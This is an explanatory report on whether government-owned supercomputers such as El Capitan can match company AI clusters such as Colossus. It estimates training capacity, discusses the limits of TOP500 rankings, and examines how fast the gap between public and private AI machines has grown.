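# Can publicly owned supercomputers keep pace with frontier AI training?

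## What would it mean for a public supercomputer to keep pace?

A supercomputer consists of thousands of processors wired together to work on one problem. For decades governments bought the largest ones, mostly for science and weapons research. Then AI companies needed similar machines to train frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, and soon outspent the public laboratories. In 2019 governments still owned the leading machines for AI work, such as Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 500 AI machines, perhaps 10–20% of the world's capacity. Companies owned about 80% of the computing power in that dataset by 2025.

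Whether a public supercomputer keeps pace depends on what its government wants it for, since a machine far too small for one purpose may be ample for another. A government may want a machine as large as any company's, or one that can train its own frontier model, or only one that can test models companies have already finished.

El Capitan, the largest public machine in that dataset, is a good example. It stands at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, and the US government uses it to develop and maintain its nuclear weapons stockpile, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported. In November 2026 it ranked second on the TOP500, the twice-yearly list of the world's most powerful supercomputers, behind a Chinese machine, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That ranking doesn't settle how El Capitan compares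 with the machines that AI companies use, and making that comparison requires a few units of measurement.

### Chips, training and precision

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and using it means multiplying big tables of those numbers together. Most of the multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip can do many at the same time. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that this is why AI chips outperform ordinary processors at this work. To decide what counts as an AI chip, Pilz and colleagues look for circuits dedicated to multiplying tables of numbers, very fast memory, and support for the short number formats used in AI training. AI chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that IFP, a US policy institute, now places in the previous generation.

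Training sets a model's parameters. In the forward pass, the model takes in a token (a word or a piece of one) and guesses what comes next. In the backward pass, the training program works backwards through the model, adjusting the parameters to improve the guess. Running a finished model needs only the forward pass. *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the forward pass at about two operations per parameter for each token and the backward pass at twice that. Training therefore takes roughly six operations per parameter per token.

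Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6×10^24 operations. Running a billion tokens of test questions and answers through the finished model takes about 2×10^20, or one part in 30,000. So an organisation that could never train the model may still have plenty of hardware to test it. The two jobs also suit different hardware. For running a model, a chip's memory speed often matters more than its arithmetic speed. Pilz and colleagues note that Nvidia's H20 roughly equals the H100 at some of this work with about a seventh of the arithmetic speed.

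Computation is counted in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. The speed of a chip or a machine is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. A slow machine can still complete a large training run by running for a long time, if nobody needs it for anything else.

A speed in FLOP/s means little without the precision, the number of bits used for each number. Pilz and colleagues compare high precision to writing out a sum of money to the cent, and low precision to rounding it to the nearest billion. Physical simulation mostly needs 64 bits because small errors build up over many steps. Neural networks tolerate much lower precision. Developers mostly trained them with 32 bits until the 2010s and moved to 16 late in that decade. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its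 data center estimates, most frontier training runs now use 8 bits, to the best of the group's knowledge.

Numbers stored in fewer bits need less memory and circuitry, so the same chip can process many more of them per second. El Capitan has 44,544 MI300A chips (LLNL, *Reference Systems*). AMD (2025), which makes the chip, lists its peak speed at each precision. Multiplying that speed by the number of chips gives the peak speed of the whole machine.

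| Precision | One MI300A chip (trillion FLOP/s) | All 44,544 chips (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 61.3 | 2.7×10^18 |
| 32-bit | 122.6 | 5.5×10^18 |
| 16-bit | 980.6 | 4.4×10^19 |
| 8-bit | 1,961.2 | 8.7×10^19 |

The 64-bit row excludes the chip's matrix circuits, which can double that rate. Without them, the total is close to LLNL's own peak figure of 2.79×10^18. Frontier training mostly doesn't use "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, so the 16-bit and 8-bit rows exclude the further doubling that AMD lists for them.

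El Capitan is thus about sixteen times faster at 16 bits than at 64. The TOP500 ranks machines by Linpack, a 64-bit linear algebra test, on which El Capitan reached 1.809×10^18 FLOP/s, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Comparing that figure with a company's 8-bit figure would understate the public machine almost fiftyfold.

To avoid this, analysts often restate speeds as H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match the machine. Epoch AI divides a site's 8-bit speed by that of one H100, 1.979×10^15 FLOP/s. By this measure, El Capitan equals about 44,000 H100s, or almost exactly one per chip. But the unit is not standard. Pilz and colleagues compare 16-bit speeds in one place and each chip's fastest format in another. The choice makes no difference for El Capitan, because both its chips and the H100 double their speed between 16 and 8 bits. But public laboratories keep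 their machines for years, and an older machine whose chips run no faster at 8 bits than at 16 counts for half as many H100s by the 8-bit method as by the 16-bit one.

### From speed to training compute

The step from a machine's speed to the size of model it could train is a single multiplication:

training compute (FLOP) = peak speed (FLOP/s) × utilisation × time (seconds)

Epoch AI works through an early example, OpenAI's image model ImageGPT. OpenAI reported using about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak of 1.25×10^14 FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1×10^21 FLOP.

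Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves, and it never comes near 100%. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that chips sit idle while they wait for data from memory or for results from other chips over the network, and that some calculations don't divide evenly among thousands of processors. The guide lists figures for large language models ranging from 25% (OpenAI's GPT-3) to 56.5% (Google's LaMDA). Epoch AI now treats 30–50% as typical of large runs. Pilz and colleagues assume 40%, a sensible middle value.

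Ninety days is a reasonable allowance for the length of a training run. Pilz and colleagues calculate that the longest runs would last about 16 months in 2030 if they kept lengthening by a factor of 1.4 a year. The same growth rate implies about three months in 2025. A laboratory could train for longer, but it would be tying up the whole machine to produce a model that newer methods had overtaken before it was finished.

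El Capitan's 16-bit peak is 4.4×10^19 FLOP/s, and 90 days is 7.8 million seconds:

4.4×10^19 × 0.4 × 7.8×10^6 ≈ 1.4×10^26 FLOP

This is its 90-day training capacity. At 30% utilisation it falls to 1.0×10^26, and at 50% it rises to 1.7×10^26. Training in 8-bit numbers would double the central figure to about 2.7×10^26, if the laboratory's staff could make that work on AMD's chips. Running at its full Linpack speed for the same 90 days, the machine would perform only 1.4×10^25 operations, a tenth of the 16-bit figure. This is another reason not to judge a machine's usefulness for AI by its TOP500 rank.

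The 40% figure may be generous here. The H100's advantage lies partly in software that Nvidia and its customers have refined over years. Pilz and colleagues cite an assessment by the analysts at SemiAnalysis that AMD's MI300X, a close relative of El Capitan's chip, was less useful for large-scale training than the H100 despite a higher theoretical speed. A network built for other work can also slow a training run, though replacing it costs only about 10–20% of the machine's price. The calculation also assumes that the laboratory devotes every chip to the run for three months. The result is best read as an upper limit on what El Capitan could do under good management.

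### Owning a machine and having the use of one

Pilz and colleagues classify a machine as private if a company owns it and public if a government body or university does. A third category, "Public/Private", covers machines with owners from both sectors and private projects that got more than 25% of their funding from a government. A company's $1 billion machine would be Public/Private if a government grant covered $300 million of it, but private if the grant were $200 million. The 25% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and it matters more as governments turn to partnerships with industry. Pilz and colleagues leave Public/Private machines out when they compare the growth of the two sectors, so a government that put all its money into partnerships would add nothing to the public total.

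Ownership doesn't reliably show who can use a machine. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the compute that AI developers use from the compute they own, because leading developers rent much of theirs. Anthropic, for instance, uses Amazon's very large site at New Carlisle. Epoch AI also lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in Memphis, which belongs to a competitor, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

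Governments can also rent AI chips, and a public body with a cloud contract may have access to more of them than one that owns a supercomputer, at least until the contract ends or the price rises. Pilz and colleagues observe that renting more than a few thousand chips, even for a short time, can cost more than academic researchers can afford.

Public ownership does not guarantee public access. El Capitan sits in LLNL's Secure Computing Facility and mainly serves a weapons simulation programme. A university group that wants to study a large language model probably has less access to it than to Amazon's servers, which it can at least rent. El Capitan still belongs in any count of public machines, because the count covers what governments own, regardless of what they let people do with it.

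### Three tests

Keeping pace can mean passing any of three tests. The relative test measures the public machine's speed as a share of the leading private machine's. The absolute test is whether the public machine can complete a frontier-sized training run in 90 days. The lag test measures how many years after a frontier model the public machine could train an equally capable one.

El Capitan fails the relative test badly. In March 2025 the leading private machine was Colossus, the Memphis site that Epoch AI now calls Colossus 1, with 200,000 Nvidia chips and a 16-bit peak of 2.0×10^20 FLOP/s. El Capitan had 22% of that peak. It cost about $600 million, against an estimated $7 billion for the hardware in Colossus, so it delivered more peak performance per dollar. But private sites have grown very fast since then, and the largest is now Colossus 2, which Epoch AI puts at 1,475,000 H100 equivalents.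 El Capitan has 44,000, or about 3% as many, so Colossus 2 could do 90 days of El Capitan's work in under three days.

The 3% figure could be too low or too high. Epoch AI counts any group of neighbouring buildings with a common owner or operator as one data center, whether or not a network joins them, and it lists three companies as users of Colossus 2. The machine that any one developer can use for a single training run may therefore be much smaller than the site. On the other hand, companies have reportedly spread some runs over several sites, so the largest single site understates the computing power they can use. A machine at 3% is unlikely to keep pace after either correction.

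El Capitan does much better on the absolute test. xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. LLNL had commissioned El Capitan the year before. On these figures, 90 days of the whole machine would have matched or exceeded the training compute of every model before Grok-3 in Epoch AI's dataset. This was still true when Colossus was more than four times as fast as El Capitan.

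The margin is thin, though, and the estimates are rough. Epoch AI says its best estimates for individual models could be off by a factor of three in either direction, and its most speculative ones, including GPT-4's, by a factor of about 31. Given that uncertainty, "close" is a fairer description of El Capitan than "passed". Whether it is still close depends on how large frontier training runs have become since, which developers seldom disclose.

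A public machine can be much slower than the largest company machine and still be fast enough for the largest training run, because companies do not build their largest machines for a single run. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company machines had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs required. Developers need the rest for experiments and for serving millions of users. If the same ratio held today, a public machine with a tenth of the leader's speed could carry out the largest run in the usual time, and one with 3% would need a little over three times as long. The ratio may well have changed, but as long as it stays well above one, comparing public machines with the largest company machine will make them look worse at training than they are.

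The lag test rests on algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a unit of training compute buys. Better methods keep raising it, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note in a study for the European Commission's research centre, so a model that only the largest machines could train this year comes within reach of smaller ones later. Suppose a frontier model takes C FLOP, a public machine can deliver K in 90 days, and the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor g each year. Then the machine catches up after n years, where

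n = log(C/K) / log(g)

For El Capitan, with a K of 1.4×10^26, the wait to match an illustrative frontier model of 10^27 FLOP is 1.8 years if efficiency triples each year and 2.8 years if it doubles. A model ten times larger adds about 2.1 years in the first case and 3.3 in the second. The wait grows with the logarithm of the frontier model's training compute, so a public machine with far less compute can still be only a few years behind.

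A cruder estimate needs no assumption about algorithms. A training run that started on El Capitan in December 2026 would finish in March 2027 with about as much compute as the largest models from before Grok-3, so on compute alone the lag is about two years. Better methods since then should shorten the lag, but only to the extent that the people running the machine know them, and companies keep many of them secret. Erben and colleagues also find that the link between training compute and capability has weakened, as developers improve models by letting them compute for longer when they answer or by training them on text that other models wrote. A laboratory that used as much training compute as a company might therefore still produce a weaker model.

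## What does the TOP500 record show, and what does it leave out?

To judge whether public machines keep pace, we need a record of when governments bought them and how fast they were. The TOP500 is the longest such record. According to TOP500, the list began as an exercise for a small conference in Germany in June 1993. Its compilers were curious about what had changed, so they repeated the exercise that November, and they have published two editions a year since.

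Entry to the TOP500 is voluntary. Operators run the Linpack test and submit their results, and the list's compilers rank the 500 fastest machines. If the owner submits nothing, the machine doesn't appear, however fast it is. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) describes the list as the machines that "happened to submit" results. The trade publication prefers to study each edition's new entries because it considers them a better guide to what people are buying.

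Linpack measures how fast a machine solves n linear equations in n unknowns. The program fills an n-by-n table with random 64-bit numbers, eliminates the unknowns one after another, works back to the solution and checks it against the original equations. The number of operations is about

(2/3)n³ + 2n²

and dividing it by the time taken gives the machine's speed. Operators usually choose the largest n that fits in memory. The arithmetic grows with the cube of n but the data only with the square, so on a big problem the chips spend less time waiting for data. With 25 million equations, El Capitan would need a little over an hour and a half.

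### Growth at the top and the spread of accelerators

The leader in June 1993 was a CM-5, made by Thinking Machines, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which reached 59.7 billion FLOP/s. LineShine, the Chinese machine that led both lists in 2026, is about 37 million times faster, equivalent to 1.7-fold growth a year over 33 years. Growth has been much slower recently. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, took first place in June 2022 with 1.1 exaflop/s (1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s). The record then took four years to double, growing about 1.2-fold a year.

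The combined speed of all 500 machines has grown faster than the speed of the top machine. Balci (2026), in *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*, gives the combined speed in June 2024 as 8.21 exaflop/s. By November 2026 it was 19.57 exaflop/s, which is growth of about 1.4-fold a year.

Much of the growth since 2010 has come from accelerators. These chips, such as the H100, work alongside a machine's ordinary processors and do many simple calculations at once. China's Tianhe-1A, which led the list in November 2010, got most of its speed from Nvidia graphics chips. Adoption was slow at first. Roughly one in eight listed systems had accelerators in late 2012, and fewer than three in ten had them in late 2019. The count reached 255 of 500 (51%) in November 2025 and 276 (55%) in June 2026, according to TOP500.

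This shift is the main reason public science machines are useful for AI. Laboratories wanted accelerators for simulation because they do more arithmetic per watt and per dollar, and the same chips turned out to suit neural networks. In June 2026, 107 of the listed systems used Nvidia's Hopper chips, the H100's generation, and 62 used the older Ampere generation. Ampere chips have no 8-bit floating-point format, though, so more than a fifth of the accelerated systems can't train at the precision that most frontier runs now use.

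### The two lists of 2026

LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, entered the list in first place in June 2026. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) gives its Linpack speed as 2.198 exaflop/s, more than 20% above El Capitan's, and its power draw as 42.2 megawatts, compared with El Capitan's 29.7. The combined speed of the list rose by a quarter in six months, from 14.99 to 18.73 exaflop/s, and LineShine accounted for almost three-fifths of the increase.

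In the November list, by contrast, the top ten did not change, and only 27 of the 500 systems were new, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever recorded "by a wide margin". Combined speed rose by about 4.5%. The fastest newcomer, at number 12, was a South Korean public machine named after the Han River, according to the Chinese news report *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026). *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) puts Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge, at number 14.

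The organisers' explanation, which 翁 relays from the trade publication Network World, is that growth has moved to "AI factories", the large clusters that companies build for AI. They also see a move from capability systems, which are built to solve one enormous problem at a time, to capacity systems, which serve many jobs and users at once.

That is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the list, because most of the AI factories aren't on it. Some of the fall may have come from laboratories keeping their machines longer, since they gain less by replacing them if the best 64-bit machine is only 1.2 times faster each year. The weakness also began before November 2026. The Next Platform had already called the November 2025 list the weakest for new machines since it began this kind of analysis in June 2024. The speed needed for last place still rose by 7% between June and November 2026, so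 purchases have not stopped.

### Why Linpack rank is a poor guide to AI training

The obvious problem with Linpack as a measure of AI performance is that it uses 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit ones. The TOP500's compilers also publish results for a second test, HPL-MxP, which is closer to AI work. It does the elimination in shorter numbers, which is fast but gives only an approximate solution, and then corrects that solution repeatedly until it is as accurate as a 64-bit one. The score is calculated from the same operation count as in ordinary Linpack, so the two scores are directly comparable.

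| Machine | Linpack (exaflop/s) | Linpack rank | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP rank | Ratio of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 1 | 7.92 | 4 | 3.6 |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 2 | 16.7 | 1 | 9.2 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 3 | 11.4 | 3 | 8.4 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 4 | 11.6 | 2 | 11.5 |

These are TOP500's figures for June 2026. TOP500 lists El Capitan's ratio as 9.6 because it divides by an older Linpack score. Aurora is a US government machine at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. LineShine is more than twice as fast as Aurora on Linpack but about two-thirds as fast on HPL-MxP.

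The distortion is larger for machines designed around AI. CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, has about 4,000 Nvidia B200 chips, judging by its core count. In June it ranked 21st on Linpack, with 0.135 exaflop/s, but seventh on HPL-MxP, with 3.3 exaflop/s, about 24 times its Linpack score. El Capitan has eleven times as many chips but only five times the HPL-MxP score. Chip designers have been giving more of each new AI chip to short-number arithmetic and less to 64-bit, so Linpack will probably become a worse guide to AI performance with each generation.

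HPL-MxP also has limits as a stand-in for training. El Capitan's score is 38% of its 16-bit peak, close to the 40% utilisation that analysts assume for training runs, but the workloads differ. The test deals with one very large table of numbers and finishes within hours. A training run works through many smaller tables, one layer of the model after another, and thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step for weeks or months, during which some of them will fail. HPL-MxP is useful for comparing public machines with one another, but it can't establish that any of them would sustain 40% utilisation through a 90-day training run.

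### Is LineShine an AI machine?

LineShine has no accelerators, unlike the other four machines above one exaflop/s. The centre in Shenzhen could not buy American accelerators because of US export controls, as 翁 notes, so its builders used 45,360 Chinese-designed LX2 general-purpose processors. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) reports that LineShine has no advanced AI chips, probably because the tools for making them are also under export control.

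However, the LX2 arguably has, at least in part, the matrix circuits, fast memory and short number formats that Pilz and colleagues look for in an AI chip. *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026) describes a chip with 304 cores and 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in the same package. It also supports SME, a set of instructions for multiplying tables of numbers. But it has only a quarter as much fast memory as El Capitan's MI300A, so a large model would have to be split among more chips, with more traffic between them.

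A better way to estimate LineShine's AI capacity is to compare it with JUPITER Booster, a German public machine with about 23,500 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips. The two have almost exactly the same HPL-MxP score, though LineShine draws 2.7 times as much power. If LineShine also matched JUPITER Booster in training, its 90-day training capacity would be about 7×10^25 FLOP, half of El Capitan's. That estimate is probably too high, because the software that companies use for training has been tuned for years on Nvidia's chips and has had no comparably long tuning on LineShine.

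LineShine is best counted as a simulation machine with a respectable amount of AI capacity, and its uses fit that description. Lei Kai, deputy director of the Shenzhen Computer Federation, lists ocean and atmospheric science, engineering simulation, drug discovery, "scientific AI" and running large models, according to SYSU (2026), the website of Sun Yat-sen University. He doesn't mention training a large language model. LineShine's first place on the TOP500 is therefore no evidence that China's government leads in public computing for AI.

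### The missing machines

Seven of the top ten machines in 2026 are public. Of the other three, two belong to the Italian energy company Eni and one, Eagle, to Microsoft. Neither Colossus nor Colossus 2 is in the top ten. Reuters reports that most of the large cloud companies choose not to compete. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls running Linpack a distraction for the owner of a private cluster. The test is short, but engineers must first tune the machine for it, and a company that sells AI services gains little from a good 64-bit score.

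Jimmy Goodrich, of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, told Reuters that LineShine would not make the top five if the big cloud companies entered. A rough calculation supports the general point. JUPITER Booster gets about 42 trillion Linpack FLOP/s per chip. At that rate, Colossus, which had 200,000 chips in March 2025, would have reached 8.5 exaflop/s, nearly four times LineShine's score. Even at half that rate, it would have led the list comfortably.

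The TOP500 leaves out most of the world's AI computing power. By the same measure, all 500 listed machines together have the Linpack speed of about 460,000 Hopper chips. Epoch AI estimates, in a figure 翁 cites, that the AI computing power installed worldwide is more than 15 million H100 equivalents, so the whole list would come to about 3% of it. This share is approximate because nearly half the listed systems have no accelerators and would do worse at AI than their Linpack speed suggests, while a few, such as CHIE-4, would do much better. No plausible correction, however, would bring the list close to a full count of AI computing.

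Many Chinese machines are missing too. Reuters reports that China stopped submitting systems in 2023, after years of US export controls. Its older entries have been dropping off the bottom of the list since. The country had 30 systems in June 2026 and 18 in November, according to OpenNET's *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* (2026), so it accounted for at least 12 of the 27 departures. LineShine provides almost all of China's remaining computing power on the list. The other 17 systems together have about 0.15 exaflop/s, roughly a quarter of the speed of Eni's faster machine.

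China certainly has more than that. In 2021 Chinese researchers won the Gordon Bell Prize, the leading award in supercomputing, for a simulation on a new Sunway machine that has never appeared on the list. Entering LineShine was therefore a choice that needs explaining. Addison Snell, who runs the research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that the owners' wish for recognition surprised him more than the machine's speed. Goodrich thinks China hopes to persuade the world that export controls don't work. China's share of the TOP500 depends on what its government is willing to disclose, so changes in that share are weak evidence of how much computing power the country has.

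### What the list is still good for

The record is much better for public machines outside China. Public laboratories answer to the governments that fund them and have good reason to advertise a high rank. Most keep their results up to date, and each entry gives the site, the builder, the chip, the number of cores and usually the power draw. Secret machines are an exception, and nobody outside the agencies that own them can say how many there are.

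An entry also contains enough to estimate what a machine could do for AI, without relying on its Linpack score at all. JUPITER Booster's entry gives 4,801,344 cores and names the chip as Nvidia's GH200. Each GH200 counts as 204 cores, 72 in its ordinary processor and 132 in its graphics chip, so the machine has 23,536 of them. At an H100's 16-bit speed of about 9.9×10^14 FLOP/s each, the total peak is 2.3×10^19 FLOP/s. Forty per cent of that for 90 days is

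2.3×10^19 × 0.4 × 7.8×10^6 ≈ 7×10^25 FLOP

The same method gives 45,000 chips for El Capitan, about 1% more than LLNL's figure of 44,544. The method works for any machine whose chip has a published 16-bit speed.

The list's dates need more care because a machine's speed can rise without any new purchase. El Capitan went from 1.742 to 1.809 exaflop/s when its operators measured it again, and TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) records that JUPITER Booster passed one exaflop/s in a new measurement of the existing machine. One project may also have two entries, such as when a laboratory installs a machine in phases. Each entry lists the country where the machine is located. Balci points out that this is most misleading in Europe, where many countries share the cost and use of the largest public machines.

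With those allowances, a public machine's first appearance on the list is a fair guide to when it arrived and how modern it was. South Korea's new machine, for example, was the fastest new system on the November 2026 list, but it uses the GH200, which belongs to the same generation as the H100 of 2022.

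## How fast has the gap between public and private AI machines grown?

The fastest known machine for AI belonged to a government in 2019 and to a company by 2025. Most of the company machines aren't on the TOP500, so the best evidence of how this happened comes from Pilz and colleagues, who looked for AI machines whether or not their owners had entered them in a ranking. They estimate that between 2019 and March 2025 the leading company machines became 2.7 times faster each year and the leading public ones 1.9 times faster. At those rates the gap doubles about every two years. It has widened faster since March 2025, mainly because no public machine with more AI computing power than El Capitan has appeared on the TOP500.

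### Finding the machines

Pilz and colleagues ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows. They used the language model GPT-4o to extract the names and chip counts of machines mentioned on the more than 20,000 websites returned. Merging duplicates left about 2,500 candidates. The team then checked candidates by hand and added machines from the TOP500, from reports on how developers had trained particular models, and from searches by two Chinese-speaking analysts.

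To qualify, a machine needed at least 1% of the speed of the fastest AI machine when it opened. By March 2025 that meant about 2,000 H100 equivalents. The full spreadsheet has 825 entries, but many are planned, doubtful, too small, possible duplicates or spread over several sites. Without those, 470 remain, of which 389 opened in 2019 or later. The growth rates are based on only the 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest at 16-bit precision when they opened.

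### When companies took the lead

The dataset shows public machines in front until at least the middle of 2023. These are the leaders that Pilz and colleagues list, with costs in 2025 dollars:

| Date | Leading machine | Owner | AI chips | 16-bit peak (FLOP/s) | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit | US government | 28,000 | 3.5×10^18 | 13 MW | $200 million |
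| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | Chinese public body | 108,000 | 6.0×10^18 | unknown | unknown |
| June 2022 | Frontier | US government | 38,000 | 1.4×10^19 | 40 MW | $600 million |
| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 25,000 | 2.4×10^19 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 200,000 | 2.0×10^20 | 300 MW | $7 billion |

A footnote in the paper gives Summit's speed as 3.5×10^19 FLOP/s, which is ten times too high. Summit had 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips, each with a peak of 1.25×10^14 FLOP/s, for a combined peak of about 3.5×10^18 FLOP/s.

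In June 2024 Meta's machine was only 1.7 times as fast as Frontier, which was then two years old. Nine months later Colossus was eight times as fast as Meta's machine. Private machines therefore overtook public ones recently and abruptly, though companies may have taken the lead earlier with machines they never announced.

It may also have come slightly later than the table suggests, because the dataset seems to undervalue Aurora, the public machine at Argonne. In the dataset, the roughly 64,000 Intel chips of Aurora's type account for 0.3% of total 16-bit performance, or about 3×10^18 FLOP/s. But Aurora has scored 1.16×10^19 FLOP/s on HPL-MxP, the TOP500's lower-precision test, so its peak must be at least that high. If Aurora reaches the same share of its peak on that test as El Capitan does, its 16-bit peak is about 3×10^19 FLOP/s, which would put it ahead of Meta's machine in June 2024.

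### How different the growth rates are

Assuming each sector grew at a constant rate, a regression of the machines' speeds on their opening dates gives growth of 2.7-fold a year for company machines (90% interval 2.5 to 2.9) and 1.9-fold for public machines (90% interval 1.6 to 2.2). If the two sectors had the same underlying growth rate, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 45 times (p = 0.022).

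There is good evidence that companies' machines grew faster than public ones, but how much faster is uncertain. The central estimates imply that the gap grew 1.4-fold a year. If companies' machines grew at the slowest estimated rate and public machines at the fastest, the gap doubled about every five years. In the opposite case it doubled every 14 months, but both extremes are unlikely.

The estimate of the public growth rate is the less reliable of the two. Governments buy few machines of this size, so a year's delay to one could shift the estimate noticeably. The estimate is probably also too high, because the regression included a public machine only if it reached the world's top ten. The speed needed for that rose steeply every year, so the sample left out public machines that fell behind.

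The starting date also raises the estimated public growth rate, because the regression begins in 2019 and leaves out Summit, the fastest public machine of the early years, which opened in 2018. El Capitan, which entered the TOP500 in November 2024, is about 13 times as fast as Summit at 16 bits, so the speed of the largest public machine grew only 1.5-fold a year. Correcting Aurora's figure would have the opposite effect, since it would add a fast machine near the end of the period. On balance, the estimate of 1.9-fold annual growth for public machines looks somewhat high, and the gap has probably grown a little faster than the central estimates imply.

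### More chips rather than better ones

For the leading machines as a whole, the 2.5-fold yearly growth came about equally from two sources. The number of chips rose 1.6-fold a year, and so did the speed of each chip. Pilz and colleagues also give the breakdown for each sector. At 8 bits it looks like this:

| Yearly growth, July 2021 to March 2025 | Company machines | Public machines |
|---|---|---|
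| Speed of the machine | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Number of chips | 2.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Speed of each chip | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold |

Chips improved at the same pace in both sectors, so the difference in growth comes entirely from how many chips each sector bought. In public machines, the 90% interval for the growth factor for chip count is 0.96 to 1.49, which is consistent with no growth.

Individual machines fit the same pattern. El Capitan has only 1.6 times as many chips as Summit, but each is nearly eight times as fast at 16-bit precision. In March 2025, Colossus had four and a half times as many chips as El Capitan, with almost exactly the same peak speed per chip, so its entire lead came from the number of chips.

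To close the gap, a government would have to buy many more chips at once, and then house and power them. Waiting for a better chip won't close it, because companies can buy the same chip or one like it.

### Cost and power

The hardware cost of the leading machines rose 1.9-fold a year, and their power needs doubled each year. Performance per watt improved only 1.34-fold a year, and almost all of that gain came from better chips. Colossus cost about 35 times as much as Summit and needed 23 times the power.

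The largest public budgets grew much more slowly. Summit cost about $200 million, and Frontier and El Capitan about $600 million each. Spending on the most expensive public machine therefore tripled while spending on the most expensive machine of any kind rose 35-fold. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to the growing commercial value of AI. A company that spends more on computing can build a better product, attract more users and raise more money for the next machine, but a science laboratory has no comparable source of income.

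The cost figures for the two sectors are not strictly comparable, however, because public laboratories usually announce what they paid, while Pilz and colleagues had to estimate the cost of most company machines, including Colossus. They multiplied the number of chips by the latest known price, added 64% for the servers and a further 23% for the network, and took off 15% as a bulk discount. They expect the true cost to be within a factor of three of the estimate 90% of the time, so Colossus may have cost anywhere from $2.3 billion to $21 billion.

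Public laboratories also tend to get larger discounts. Pilz and colleagues cite a trade press report that Summit's buyers paid close to half the usual price for its graphics chips. Discounts of that size help explain why Colossus cost nearly twelve times as much as El Capitan but was only four and a half times as fast, so comparing spending overstates the gap in hardware.

Power estimates are on firmer ground because they depend mostly on the chips' published ratings. For Colossus the calculation is

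200,000 chips × 700 watts × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 313 megawatts

where 2.03 allows for processors, network switches and storage, and 1.10 for cooling and losses in the power supply. Where an owner had reported a machine's power, the estimates from this method tracked the reported figures closely, with a correlation of 0.97. Even so, the allowance of 2.03 comes from one Nvidia server design, and it may not suit other companies' chips.

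### The share of all AI computing power

Total computing power matters as well as the performance of the leading machines, because a large technology company may own dozens of AI machines and a government only a few. Companies owned a little under 40% of the performance in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The public share fell from about 60% to about 15%, and machines with mixed ownership made up the rest. Public computing power still grew, by a factor of 1.8 a year according to Epoch AI, while company computing power grew by a factor of 2.7.

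Colossus alone accounts for almost a fifth of the performance in the dataset, but without it the companies' share would still be about 75%. The public total is more concentrated, with El Capitan making up more than a quarter of it.

The main weakness of these shares is that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing power, and covers it unevenly. When Pilz and colleagues compared their chip counts with outside estimates of what each company owned, they found that the dataset included about 43% of Meta's Nvidia H100s, 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. It also included less than 4% of the TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for its own use. Governments publish much more about their machines, so the missing capacity is mostly private, and the true public share is lower than 15%.

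Public machines held roughly between 1.5% and 15% of the world's total capacity. They held 15% of the capacity in the dataset, which covers only a tenth to a fifth of the total. If the dataset includes every public machine and all the missing capacity belongs to companies, the public share was between 1.5% and 3%. If the search missed public and private machines at the same rate, the share was 15%. Governments are more open about their machines than companies are, which suggests that the true figure is closer to the low end.

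A few smaller errors make the public share look too low. Correcting Aurora's figure would raise the share from 15% to about 17%. China keeps some of its public machines secret, and the search may have missed them. The 1% rule leaves out many university machines, though it also excludes small company machines. None of these errors is large enough to offset the missing company capacity.

The effect on the trend is harder to judge. Google was already using TPUs in large numbers in 2019, so leaving most of them out probably makes the companies' share at the start too low and the later rise too steep. But companies may have grown more secretive as AI became more valuable, which would hide part of the rise. Neither effect is large enough to explain the public sector's loss of its majority, though the starting figure of 60% is less reliable than the direction of change.

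### Private sites since March 2025

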